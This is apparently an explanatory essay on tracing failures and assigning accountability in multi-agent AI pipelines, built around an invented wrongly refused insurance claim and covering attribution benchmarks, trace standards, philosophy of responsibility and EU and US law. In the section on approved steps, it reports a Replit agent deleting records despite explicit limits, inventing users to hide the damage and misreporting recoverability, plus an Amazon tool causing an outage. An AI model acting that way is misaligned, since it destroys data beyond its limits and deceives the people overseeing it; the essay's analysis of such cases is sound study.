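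A log lists steps in time order, so the coverage agent's finding may appear right after an unrelated message. Other researchers have tried turning the same logs into causal graphs, which link each step to the earlier steps it depended on. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, a system in which a model divides the task into parts and writes down what each part should have achieved. The model then traces a part that fell short back to an agent and a step.

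CHIEF attributes the failure to a step if it turned good input into bad output. If the input was already bad, the search moves upstream. CHIEF excludes mistakes that a later agent corrected. In the kitchen floor case, it would rule out the coverage agent and identify the document reader, provided the trace included the plumber's note.

The DCFA method also builds a graph of dependencies, then tests possible corrections around the main suspect. It uses a model to estimate how each correction would have changed the result, without re-running the agents. The table gives the share of steps that each method identified correctly in Who&When.

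| Method | 126 failures of automatically generated teams | 58 failures of hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, GPT-4o (2025) | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| One step at a time, average of six newer models | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| DCFA, average of the same six models | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF | 52.0% | 29.3% |

Newer models helped a little with the old method, and the graphs helped considerably more. But the benchmark is small. For the hand-built systems, 29.3% is 17 of 58 failures, and the best of the six models with DCFA found 14. A difference of three failures is too small to rank the two methods reliably.

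Both methods also use information that an insurer may lack. DCFA receives the correct answer to the original question. CHIEF looks up worked solutions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of questions that also supplied the tasks in Who&When. If those solutions include the one for the task it is diagnosing, its score is weak evidence of how well it would diagnose a new failure.

### When experts disagree

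All these scores assume that every failure has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several reasonable ones. In the paper's example, two analysts agree about what happened but disagree about what the agents should have done. One thinks the agents should have searched the web first and blames the step where they wrote code. The other accepts writing code first and blames a different step.

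Three experts hired by In, Kim and colleagues independently judged every step of 289 logs. An expert who considered a step a cause of failure also described what the agent should have done instead. The experts' judgments differed in up to about 60% of cases. The resulting benchmark, MP-Bench, ranks the steps by how many experts blamed them rather than forcing a consensus, so a developer can start with those that all three chose.

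On this benchmark, language models asked several times found many of the same causes as the experts. Kim and colleagues conclude that models had seemed bad at finding causes because earlier benchmarks accepted only one cause per failure. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model will also match an accepted answer more easily when it has several attempts and there are several accepted answers. Experts can also disagree because they were careless or the log was hard to interpret.

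Annotators agreed more often in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), where three people independently chose the same point of failure in 396 of 536 cases (74%) and at least two agreed in 96%. They each named a single point, while the MP-Bench experts could mark any number of steps and so had more ways to differ. The three annotators agreed less about the kind of failure than about where it occurred, choosing exactly the same set of categories in only 52% of cases. The high agreement with MAST's definitions (a kappa of 0.88) therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to other definitions.

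For the kitchen floor, a third analyst might blame the insurer's pipeline design, rather than the document reader or a missing check, because the agent that applies exclusions can't open the documents. That design decision isn't a step in the trace, so a method that has to name an agent and a step can't identify it as the cause. Identifying a cause also doesn't settle who is accountable, and Wang, Wang and colleagues warn against using DCFA to judge accountability automatically.

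### What a trace has to contain

A trace needs to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each agent could have known and done. Chen, Wang and colleagues recorded each agent's input and output, its tool calls and their results, the prompts, the available tools and the system's code. A company that acts on its agents' decisions needs to record a few more items.

| Item | Question it answers in the invented claim |
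|---|---|
| Inputs | Did the coverage agent receive the plumber's words or only "long-term seepage"? |
| Versions | Which model, prompt, policy text and combining rule were in use that day? |
| Sources | Which file and which line did the cause come from, and has the file changed since? |
| Tool results | Did the search for earlier claims fail, or did it find none? |
| Permissions | Could the coverage agent have opened the note if it had tried? |

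Permissions are easy to leave out of a log because an agent's lack of access produces no event to record. Without them, an investigator cannot tell whether an agent neglected to check something or had no means of checking it. A log that covers only the planned handoffs also misses what agents do to each other's work in a shared workspace, as happened in Sumner's project.

Several general standards cover parts of this list. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines an identifier that one program passes to the next, so that a company can join records from separate systems into one trace. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, has conventions for generative AI with fields for the model, the agent and the tool call. In the 2025 version, recording the text of prompts and answers was optional and off by default, partly because it can contain personal data. An insurer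 that kept that default would store even less than the output-only logs in Who&When contain.

PROV, another W3C standard, published in 2013, is the closest fit for recording sources. It describes which document came from which, through what activity, and on whose behalf. With PROV, the insurer could record that the document reader derived the cause of damage from the plumber's note. Records of permissions usually have to come from the log of the system that controls access. Some laws also require companies to keep certain records, whatever these voluntary standards recommend.

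### Stated reasons and actual ones

Even a complete trace contains only the reasons an agent wrote down. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, so the explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are old now, but the same test can be run on any model.

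If the coverage agent writes that it refused because of seepage, the insurer can check this by changing the cause in the record and running the agent again. If the agent still refuses, its decision didn't depend on seepage.

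## Who is accountable when no component owns the decision

Suppose the insurer's developers trace the wrong refusal to the document reader, which missed one word in the plumber's note. They now know what to fix, but the customer still doesn't know who at the insurer has to explain the refusal, correct it and bear the consequences. The document reader can't do any of this, and no employee looked at the claim.

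### Four questions about one refusal

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and two other concepts are easy to confuse with both.

To cause an outcome is to do something without which it would not have happened. To be morally responsible for it is to deserve blame or praise. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, gives the usual conditions for moral responsibility: the person's act or omission was a cause, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. To be accountable is to have to answer for the outcome to someone entitled to ask. To be liable is to have a legal duty to pay for it or put it right.

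Each of the four can fall on a different party. Suppose an engineer warned the insurer's product manager that the document reader often missed the word "no" in handwriting, and the manager launched the pipeline anyway.

| Question | Answer in the invented claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the refusal? | The document reader | A correct reading would have led to payment |
| Who is morally responsible? | The product manager | The manager knew of the fault and could have added a check |
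| Who is accountable? | The head of claims | The job includes explaining refusals to the ombudsman |
| Who is liable? | The insurance company | It owes the payment under its contract with the customer |

Without the engineer's warning, it would be much less clear that anyone deserved blame. The head of claims would still have to explain the refusal, and the company would still owe the money.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a superior or an ombudsman. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish, but others can act on its findings.

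Bovens wrote about public institutions in the European Union, but the definition also suits a company. Under it, an insurer doesn't become accountable by publishing its traces, because nobody has to examine them and the insurer doesn't have to answer questions about them. Control also differs from accountability, because the insurer can control the pipeline by capping payments in advance without anyone having to justify a decision afterwards.

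An AI agent can produce an explanation and answer questions about it, but cannot face consequences as a person does. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that human operators know before they act that a bad decision may affect their own future, which makes it safer to delegate work to them. When an AI system makes a bad decision, people change the system or its permissions. Accountability is "displaced outward" to the people and organisations around the system.

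These people need not have caused the harm. According to Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, an institution may make someone accountable because that person has the money to compensate victims, can explain what happened, or holds a senior position. The insurer can therefore decide, before its pipeline refuses anyone, who will answer for refusals.

### Formal and effective authority

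In a pipeline, the component with the right to decide may have little influence on the result, which makes it harder to assign accountability to whoever made the decision. Economists have studied the same problem in companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the actual control over decisions.

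In their model, a superior and a subordinate both investigate a set of possible projects. The superior finds out which project is best for her with probability E, and the subordinate finds out which is best for him with probability e. If the superior is informed, she chooses for herself. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice could turn out worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has effective authority with probability

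(1 − E) × e.

If E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, the superior makes her own choice in 10% of cases and accepts the subordinate's in 81%, although she has the formal right to decide in every case.

The model also explains why a sensible superior might do this. Let B be the value to her of her best project, α the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's choice, and g(E) the cost of informing herself. Her expected gain is

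E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E).

The more often her subordinate is informed, the less a superior gains from being informed herself. If he is informed with probability e, being fully informed instead of uninformed is worth B × (1 − eα) to her, before the cost of becoming informed. With α at 0.9, that is 55% of B if he is informed half the time, but only 19% if he is informed 90% of the time.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift effective authority further towards subordinates, such as when a superior has too many subordinates to supervise or must decide quickly. A superior who starts investigating only when the report arrives may also run out of time and have to accept it. A coordinator that receives only finished findings from dozens of specialists meets all of these conditions. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates differ from their superiors because they have interests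 of their own, such as a career, whereas a specialist in a pipeline is more likely to differ from the coordinator because of its errors or its instructions. For example, a fraud agent told never to miss a fraud will flag too many honest customers.

If a coordinator may overrule the fraud agent but always accepts its verdict, the coordinator has formal authority and the fraud agent has effective authority. The coordinator in the kitchen-floor claim had even less power, because the person who wrote its rule had already decided that it must refuse after one negative finding.

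### How often would the result change?

An insurer can measure a component's effective authority on closed claims by changing that component's judgment, rerunning the later stages and counting how often the result changes.

Suppose the coverage agent and the fraud agent review 1,000 claims. Both decide in the customer's favor on 860, only the coverage agent objects to 90, only the fraud agent objects to 40, and both object to 10. The table compares two coordinators.

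| Change | Coordinator pays if the loss is covered and the claim is genuine | Coordinator always follows the fraud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the coverage agent's finding | Result changes in 95% of claims | Never |
| Reverse the fraud agent's finding | 90% | 100% |
| Replace the coordinator with a line of code that applies its rule | Never | Never |

Under the rule in the first column, the coverage agent's finding matters whenever the fraud agent finds the claim genuine, which happens 950 times. Like the degrees of responsibility described earlier, these percentages can add up to more than 100% because they are not shares of one decision.

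The coordinator needs a different test from the specialists. Its output is the result, so reversing that output always changes the result. The test should instead measure how often the coordinator's output differs from what the specialists' findings would produce without it. Here it never differs for either coordinator, so both only nominally decide the result.

Reversing a finding also exaggerates the influence of a component that almost always gives the same finding. A fraud agent that labeled every claim genuine would score as highly influential on this test, even though it contributed nothing. The insurer should therefore also replace the agent's findings with those of another competent model. If the two models disagree on 4% of claims, the choice of fraud model can change at most 4% of results.

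Owning a decision means having the right to make it, seeing the evidence it depends on, and being able to change it. No component met all three conditions in the kitchen-floor claim.

| Component | Right to decide the claim | Saw the plumber's note | Could have changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | No | Yes | Yes, by reading the note correctly |
| Coverage agent | No | No | Only by departing from its instructions |
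| Coordinator | Yes | No | No, because of its rule |

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers conclude that nobody at all may be responsible for such an outcome. Applied to a pipeline, their argument runs as follows.

1. A person is morally responsible for a decision only if that person had enough knowledge of it and enough control over it.
2. When a pipeline decides a claim, nobody has enough of both.
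3. Therefore, nobody is morally responsible for the decision.

Matthias (2004) gives the best-known version in *The responsibility gap*. He starts with ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for the consequences as long as the machine behaves that way, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. This arrangement fails for machines that learn while in use. In one of his examples, a vehicle on Mars learns from experience which ground it can cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to drive there, and the programmer could not have known what it would learn.

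Matthias adds that a machine which learns by trial and error has to make errors, so an error doesn't prove that someone built it badly. When an accident is nobody's fault, society usually shares the cost through taxes or insurance. But in the kitchen-floor claim, the customer bears the whole cost unless somebody at the insurer answers for the refusal.

The insurer's agents don't have to learn from the claims they process, so Matthias's argument doesn't fit them exactly. But developers still can't predict how a language model will read each handwritten note, and they have no list of rules that shows what it has learned. This weakens their knowledge and control even if the model never changes.

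The division of work provides a separate argument for the second premise. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. At the insurer, three teams each knew their own part of the pipeline, but none controlled all of it. One chose the document reader, another wrote the coverage agent's instructions, and a third wrote the coordinator's rule.

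Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in 1996. As Cooper and colleagues recount, she listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating software errors as unavoidable "bugs", blaming the computer as if it could be at fault, and owning software while refusing liability for it. The insurer's customer could face all four. The teams blame one another, the developers call the misreading a known limit of the technology, the call centre says that "the system" refused the claim, and the model's supplier has excluded liability in its terms of service.

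Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, add that agents act faster than people can intervene. Even someone who would have recognised a mistake therefore cannot stop it in time.

### Where the argument can fail

One objection to the first premise is that people often answer for a role without knowing about or controlling each case. A minister answers to parliament for a department's mistakes, and a head of claims can answer for refusals in the same way. Thompson also restricts the excuse of ignorance. Executives who didn't foresee a particular mistake are still at fault if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

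A defender of the gap can reply that someone can be answerable for a role without deserving blame. If the head of claims took every reasonable precaution, the customer may be entitled to an explanation but has no grounds for moral condemnation. Bovens similarly warns that when a forum holds the person at the top to account for everything, the punishment may bear little relation to what that person did. The objection therefore shows that someone can be accountable for every refusal, but not that someone is always to blame.

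The second premise faces a stronger objection, because people chose the pipeline's rules, permissions and checks. Medsker and Virmani argue that calling a system "autonomous" hides these choices. If an agent deletes a company's live database, somebody gave it permission and somebody approved its use. Similarly, somebody at the insurer decided that the agent applying exclusions would not see the documents.

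Even if the designers didn't know about this customer's note, they may have known how often such errors occur. If tests on closed claims showed that 4% of records were wrong, the insurer knew that about 40 of every 1,000 customers would have a wrong record, though not which 40. It could have checked the documents before every refusal. This knowledge and control are enough to make someone responsible for running the pipeline without such a check, even if they don't justify blame for a single misreading.

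Many people also contribute to a pipeline's design, as Thompson concedes. Some may have left, and others may have lacked either knowledge of a fault or the power to correct it. He proposes that an organisation should name people in advance to monitor its structure and correct or report its faults, and that they will be to blame if they fail to do so. They need to be knowledgeable and independent, which can conflict because the people who know a system best often work closely with those who built it.

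When several teams contribute to a decision, each can also excuse itself by pointing to another. In the earlier example with two wrong refusals, the coverage team can say that the fraud agent would have stopped the payment anyway, and the fraud team can say the same about the coverage agent. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one team, it works for both, which would mean that nobody caused the refusal. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome without any other sufficient cause. By that standard, both agents' findings caused the refusal.

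Other philosophers deny that responsibility requires individual fault. Luciano Floridi proposed in 2016 that when harmless-looking actions in a network combine into harm, everyone who contributed should by default bear full responsibility, whatever they intended. He took the idea partly from strict liability, under which a person can owe compensation without being at fault. His proposal gives every contributor a reason to prevent the harm, but it initially holds the clerk who scanned the note as responsible as the manager who ignored a warning, and relies on later exceptions to distinguish them. Floridi also counts software among the contributors, although it cannot pay compensation.

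Responsibility can also belong to a group. Christian List (2021) compares AI systems with companies because both can pursue goals without being human. He tentatively argues that either could be morally responsible under certain conditions. He would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes uses only if developers build them to function as moral agents or someone has agreed to take over their liability.

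Thompson doubts that much depends on whether a company is a moral agent. A court can fine it either way, and its members still bear the consequences. He objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because individuals who did wrong could then escape responsibility.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with many hands. The table applies them to the insurer.

| Approach | Who answers for the refusal | Main weakness |
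|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The insurance company | The people at fault may face no consequences |
| Hierarchical | The head of claims, who can then question subordinates | One person takes the blame for what others did |
| Collective | Any employee involved with the pipeline | It ignores how much each employee contributed |
| Individual | Each employee, according to contribution | Outsiders can rarely establish the contributions |

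The approaches can work together. The company can compensate the customer at once, the head of claims can explain the refusal to the ombudsman, and the insurer can then use its traces to find out who ignored which warning.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap is not always a problem. For pipelines, the most plausible gap is narrow and arises when nobody deserves blame for a particular wrong decision, because the designers took reasonable care and the error was still bound to happen occasionally. This doesn't excuse anyone from explaining the decision or compensating the customer. Even in such cases, Thompson thinks some responsibility may be left over, because the damage an organisation does can exceed what its members can reasonably answer for.

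### The person who signs off

The usual remedy is to have a person approve each decision. That person has formal authority but may have little real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a moral crumple zone in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and those who built it.

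In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that companies could create such positions in chains of AI agents by including human experts only to absorb liability. A person who approves a decision may have little control over it. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, operators of the Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and lacked training in the highly complex system.

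An insurance employee has more than ten seconds, but a heavy workload can cause the same problem. Suppose a reviewer receives 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day and needs ten minutes to read the documents behind each one. She can read the documents for 48 claims and has to approve the other 152 from a summary. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, her E is at most 0.24. For the kitchen floor, the summary would probably have given seepage as the cause, so she would have approved the refusal.

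Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, and that they pay less attention to each alarm when alarms are frequent and many are false. Reading long traces and switching between cases also make errors harder to find. Over time, reviewers who no longer handle ordinary claims may lose the skill they need for difficult ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose software that would let routine decisions through quickly and require a written reason or manual work when a case is uncertain or important.

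A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 96% of the recommendations are right, a perfect reviewer approves 96%, while a reviewer who overturns only 1% of all recommendations catches at most a quarter of the errors. The insurer can mix in closed claims whose recommendations it knows are wrong, then measure how often reviewers correct them and how often they change right recommendations to wrong ones. These are the repair and harm rates that apply to any other stage.

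Matthias thinks that requiring human experts often defeats the purpose of the machine. In his example, a program diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, so an expert cannot check every diagnosis. Insurers have claims handlers, but having them reread every file would use up much of the time the pipeline saves. Allianz's Australian system has a more limited human check, in which an employee decides on each payment after one agent has summarised the other agents' findings. How much the employee actually decides depends on how often they open the files and overrule the recommendation, but Allianz's accounts of the system don't include those figures.

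### Approved steps, unapproved outcome

Even a careful reviewer can miss harm that arises only when many decisions combine. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that oversight often operates at the wrong level, because people authorise a task and the software checks individual operations, while the harm appears in the outcome. A record could list 47 approved operations without showing their combined effect.

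In one of Huang's cases, Amazon engineers had authorised an AI tool to help them write code. The tool decided to delete and recreate a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. In another, an investor used an agent from Replit to build a database product. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 executives' records, invented 4,000 users to hide the damage, and wrongly told him he could not recover the data.

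The Replit case only partly supports Huang's argument, because the investor had set limits and written the key ones in capital letters. When an agent ignores an explicit limit, people have lost control of it, which is a different problem from an outcome that emerges from permitted steps.

To see the second problem on its own, suppose the insurer's coverage agent can ask a customer for another document whenever a file looks incomplete. Each request is polite and within the rules, but if 15% of the remaining customers give up after each one, 56% will have given up after five. The insurer then keeps money it owes, although no agent has refused a claim and nobody has decided to discourage customers. As in the discursive dilemma, the overall result can be indefensible even when each step that led to it is defensible.

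A reviewer who approved the letters one at a time would find nothing wrong. The insurer needs someone who is accountable for the share of valid claims that customers abandon and who can limit the number of requests.

### Proposals for assigning an owner

The simplest technical proposal is to attach a person to every agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential, issued by a human owner, that gives an agent certain permissions for a set period. The owner can withdraw them earlier if the agent misbehaves. An investigator can then find out who authorised the agent. But if four managers own the insurer's four agents, responsibility for the customer's case is still divided among four people, even though each can be identified. The credential also doesn't show whether the document reader's owner could have known about the misreading.

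*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues, aims to preserve responsibility along a whole chain of delegation. It proposes that an agent delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise divide the task until each part is verifiable. An agent that passes work on would remain answerable for it. If A delegates to B and B to C, A could hold B liable for C's failure, and B could then seek compensation from C. A would also receive a signed report that B had checked C's work.

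No user could check every agent in a long chain, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person to renew its authority. The system would also keep a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

The proposed framework will be hard to apply to insurance claims. No automatic test can settle whether a loss counts as "long-term seepage", and dividing the question further would add handoffs where information can be lost. A signed report from B is also only another intermediate judgment, which A may accept without looking at C's work. Huang infers from the demand for verifiable outcomes that if nobody can specify the expected outcome, the user has given the agent a licence rather than delegated a task. It then remains unclear who answers for what the agent does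 with that licence.

An agent can accept liability only if a person or company behind it will pay. The chain of compensation claims is therefore useful when the agents belong to different companies, for example if the insurer rents its document reader from a supplier. If the insurer owns all the agents, it would only be claiming money from itself.

Escalation thresholds determine when a person has to take over. Tomašev and colleagues base them on how serious a failure is and whether anyone can undo it. Software may reassign a failed task automatically if the effects are reversible, but has to stop or call a person if the task is critical and the effects are irreversible. The insurer might instead escalate any finding with confidence below 0.8. That would not have caught the kitchen floor error if the document reader had been confident in its mistake. A threshold based on the result, such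 as reviewing every refusal, would have worked better. In the invented set of 1,000 claims, reading the documents before each of the 140 refusals would take a person about 23 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. The insurer would still pay some false claims without any human review.

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) describes software that learns how much authority to transfer in each situation, whereas other systems use handwritten rules. A learned policy could adapt better to unusual cases, but it would also make the transfer of authority another judgment inside the pipeline that someone would have to answer for.

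Named decision rights address this more directly. For each kind of decision, the insurer writes down who may set the rule, who may overrule a result, and who must explain it to the customer. The head of claims might answer for all refusals and the rate of abandoned claims, while the owner of the document reader has to report its error rate to the head of claims every month. This resembles Thompson's proposal for named overseers and has the same weakness, because naming people doesn't give them knowledge, time or independence. To avoid being in a moral crumple zone too, the head of claims needs access to the original files and the results of tests on closed claims, as well as the power to change the coordinator's rule or stop the pipeline.

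## What the law says about decisions made in parts

The insurer can put its head of claims in charge of explaining refusals, but courts and regulators have their own rules about who must answer for them. Legislators wrote most of those rules with one decision, one product or one employer in mind. In a case about a pipeline, a court first has to determine which part counts as the decision and which company is responsible for it.

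### A score that is already a decision

The leading European case is *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, decided it in 2023. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and gives lenders the score.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also pointed out that the lenders made the actual decisions.

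Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

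The CJEU held that calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision with a significant effect on the person scored. It read "decision" broadly to include the result of a credit calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the German court had found, banks refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low. The ruling therefore covers a score on which the recipient "draws strongly".

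The court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand that SCHUFA explain the logic behind its score. She could not get the explanation from the lender either, because lenders generally don't have it. The insurer's coordinator is in the same position as the lender when it refuses a claim because of a finding but never received the grounds for that finding.

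The ruling sets no threshold for "strongly". The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so future cases will need similar evidence. An insurer that replays closed claims to measure an agent's effective authority would produce such evidence, which could be used against the insurer.

Suppose another company supplies the fraud agent's score, and an employee of the insurer signs every refusal. In the invented set of 1,000 claims, the fraud agent objected to 50. If the employee upholds 48 of those objections, the score determines the outcome of nearly every claim the agent objects to, much as SCHUFA's did, and her signature probably doesn't take the score outside Article 22. If she opens the files and upholds only 30, the insurer has a much better argument that she makes the decisions.

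The supplier's role also affects who has the duties under Article 22. SCHUFA was a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how to process personal data. A supplier that only processes the insurer's files on the insurer's instructions is a "processor", and those duties then remain with the insurer. If the coordinator refuses a claim with no human involved, the customer hardly needs to rely on the SCHUFA ruling, because the insurer's own refusal is an automated decision.

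The court's reading of Article 22 still applies. The European Commission proposed changing the article in November 2025. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposed the change, the new wording would no longer have been a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped this change. The wider package of GDPR amendments was still before the Council and Parliament in July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that it is not yet law.

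### The supplier as the employer's agent

The closest American case is about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and he says he was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday but none of the employers.

American employment discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another and under its control. The legal agent in this case would be Workday, the company, not its software.

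Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) go ahead, reasoning that employers can't escape liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to somebody else. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* recounts that she distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the claim of disparate impact, which is that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever anyone intended.

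Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends this theory and tries to define its limits. A company that supplies a candidate database without scoring provides only a tool, and only the employer answers for its use. A company whose software rejects people before anyone opens their file is an agent. For software that only recommends, Chang would look at what recruiters do. If they can reject its recommendations but almost never do, the supplier is an agent. This test is close to the CJEU's, although the two courts worked from unrelated laws.

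Control is the weak point in the argument that a supplier is the employer's agent, because the employer can't inspect or direct the supplier's scoring rules. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer never uses it, and that employers can switch features off, override results or cancel the contract. But almost any software customer can cancel, so this test would make nearly every supplier subject to control. Only the software's weight in the decision would then separate agents from toolmakers, and Workday disputes how much weight its software has.

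No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was the employers' agent. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 did. In September 2026 the applicants asked her to certify a much larger class action. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked her to dissolve the existing group. Judge Lin plans to hear the class-action question in March.

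Workday's filings show how a divided system can help a defendant. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's argument that two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data and left each customer to configure them. If that is right, one trial can't resolve every applicant's claim. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the applicants contend that the tools apply common screening logic across employers. If they lose this point, each of them could still sue alone, but few would over a single rejected application.

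### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties in advance, by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which the act lists mainly by purpose. The list includes recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. It doesn't include claims on household policies, so the strictest rules don't apply to the kitchen-floor pipeline, though they would apply to a hiring pipeline with the same design.

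Suppose an employer buys a CV reader from one company and a scoring agent from another, and builds its own coordinator to rank applicants.

| Role | Who has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The employer, because it assembled the system and uses it under its own name | Manage risks, test accuracy, build in logging and human oversight |
| Deployer | Also the employer | Appoint competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, inform applicants |
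| Supplier of a component | The two other companies | Agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs |

If the second company sells its agent specifically for scoring applicants, it is also the provider of a high-risk system. The written agreement depends on the employer knowing its suppliers beforehand, but a coordinator that chooses them while it runs would leave no time to negotiate one.

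The act also says that a system on the list is not high-risk if it performs only a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome. A developer could try to describe every specialist as preparatory, much as SCHUFA described its score. But the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a fraud or credit score can't qualify. A plain document reader has a better chance, even though a misread document can decide the case.

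People affected by a high-risk system will have a right to an explanation from the deployer of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. This is useful in a pipeline because one company has to explain the whole decision, including the parts it bought. But no court has yet said whether "the role of the system" means one sentence about automated ranking or an account of each intermediate judgment.

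These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the law entered into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so it will have little practical use before those dates.

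### Defective software and missing evidence

The AI Act gives an injured person no right to compensation, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive does. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet.

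Its rules on components suit pipelines fairly well. A component can be software or a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either maker, and the two makers then divide it between themselves. The component's maker is not liable if the fault lay in the design of the larger product or in the instructions it received. The company behind the insurer's coverage agent could use this defence, because its agent correctly applied the exclusion to the record it was given.

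The component's maker is liable only if the integration was within the main manufacturer's control, which includes integration by others with the manufacturer's consent. If a coordinator picks a component during a run, a court would have to decide whether the manufacturer consented in advance by building the coordinator. It probably did, since it designed the coordinator to make that choice, but this hasn't been tested in court.

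The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Since the evidence is usually in the company's hands, the directive eases this in several ways:

- Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned.
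- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. If it never stored a trace, it has nothing to disclose, so the presumption for withholding evidence may not apply. The presumption for excessive difficulty could still help the claimant, and the company would find it hard to rebut without a trace.

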